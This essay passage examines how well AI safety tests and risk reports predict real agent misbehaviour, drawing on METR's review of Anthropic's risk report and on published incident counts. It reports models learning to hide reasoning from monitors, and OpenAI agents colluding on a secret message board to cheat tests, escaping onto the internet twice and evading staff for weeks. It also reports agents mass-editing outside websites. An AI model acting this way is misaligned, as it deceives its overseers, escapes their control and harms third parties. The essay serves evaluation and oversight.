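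Many monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, and training can undermine them. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out the parts that would alert a monitor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses two problems at Anthropic: training that exposed written reasoning to this kind of pressure, and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored.

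### METR's October 2026 review

On 20 October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

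METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It could still agree that the risk was low, because a misaligned model poses little catastrophic risk if it can't do catastrophic harm. But METR might stop agreeing as models become more capable, even if their alignment gets no worse. METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 with its own tasks, so its judgement about capability also relied partly on trends and expert opinion.

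Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably their most serious criticism. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company's methods lead it to report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after reading such a report. A long report by careful people can therefore be weak evidence if they would have written much the same thing had the risk been higher.

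The reviewers saw the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but didn't change the conclusions. Those conclusions are clearly more critical than those of METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clearly represented. By October METR's reviewers were judging a stronger model, so the increased criticism doesn't show that Anthropic's work had become worse.

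### Comparing tests with events

In December 2025 AISI reported that models were improving rapidly on its replication tests, but that it had no evidence of them trying to replicate or sandbag spontaneously. That statement covered models released up to October 2025. Ten months later, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June 2026.

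The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests set up a secret message board, swapped ideas about how to cheat, and eventually broke out onto the internet. Staff didn't notice for weeks. Two days after staff found the escape and cleaned up the system, the models broke out again. OpenAI shut them down only after the Hugging Face breach in July.

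These events don't contradict AISI's statement, because the agents weren't reported to have replicated or sandbagged. They were cheating to get higher scores, which is almost the opposite of sandbagging. But they got around barriers, communicated with each other and avoided notice for weeks, all of which would help an agent that tried to replicate. It would therefore have been a mistake to infer from AISI's finding that agents would generally stay within their limits.

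A single well-documented case can disprove a claim that agents never do something. It can also show that a safeguard doesn't work, as the second breakout did. Such cases are much harder to use for checking whether tests predict how often agents misbehave.

One difficulty is that companies choose which incidents to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that took over a German wiki for programmers and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this because it considered the incident similar to others it had shared, and it acknowledged that standards for disclosure were overdue. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that outside researchers then found ten more websites, while *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026)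 reports 12 or more. ITPro adds that the agents' use of the ten sites was more like spam than hacking. The wiki edits could count as one incident or as thousands, so the total depends on how incidents are counted as well as on what the company discloses.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar problem. METR found 24 incidents in public documents, and 21 came from Anthropic's reports on three models. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more than other companies' agents, or Anthropic may publish more details. We can't tell which from the number alone.

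Comparing cases with test results also requires knowing how many times agents had a similar opportunity and how many cases went unnoticed or unpublished. Suppose there were 10,000 comparable jobs and 19 published cases. The rate would be 0.19% if those were all the cases, but 1.9% if only one case in ten was detected and published. A test's prediction of 1% could therefore be about five times the true rate or about half of it.

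Many of the best-known cases also happened during tests. AISI's July incident and the breakouts from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show what agents did in badly contained evaluations, often with safeguards switched off. They are good evidence about the risk of running such evaluations, but weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary work for customers. METR's list is more useful for judging ordinary work, because it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use. METR also warns that many of them are hard to interpret because the public descriptions give little detail.

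Tests have had some success at predicting what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Anthropic attributes its models' incidents partly to poor security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But a broad description is easy to match to an event afterwards, and Anthropic hadn't predicted how often these problems would occur or how serious they would be. Its interpretation of the events also changed. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

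Better records would make it easier to settle such questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, including logs of an agent's activity and information about its tools. Investigators could use these records to check whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, and to recreate the situation as a test for other models. Before releasing a model, developers could also publish the rate of misbehaviour they expect, then have an outside group count how often it occurs in a random sample of real jobs.
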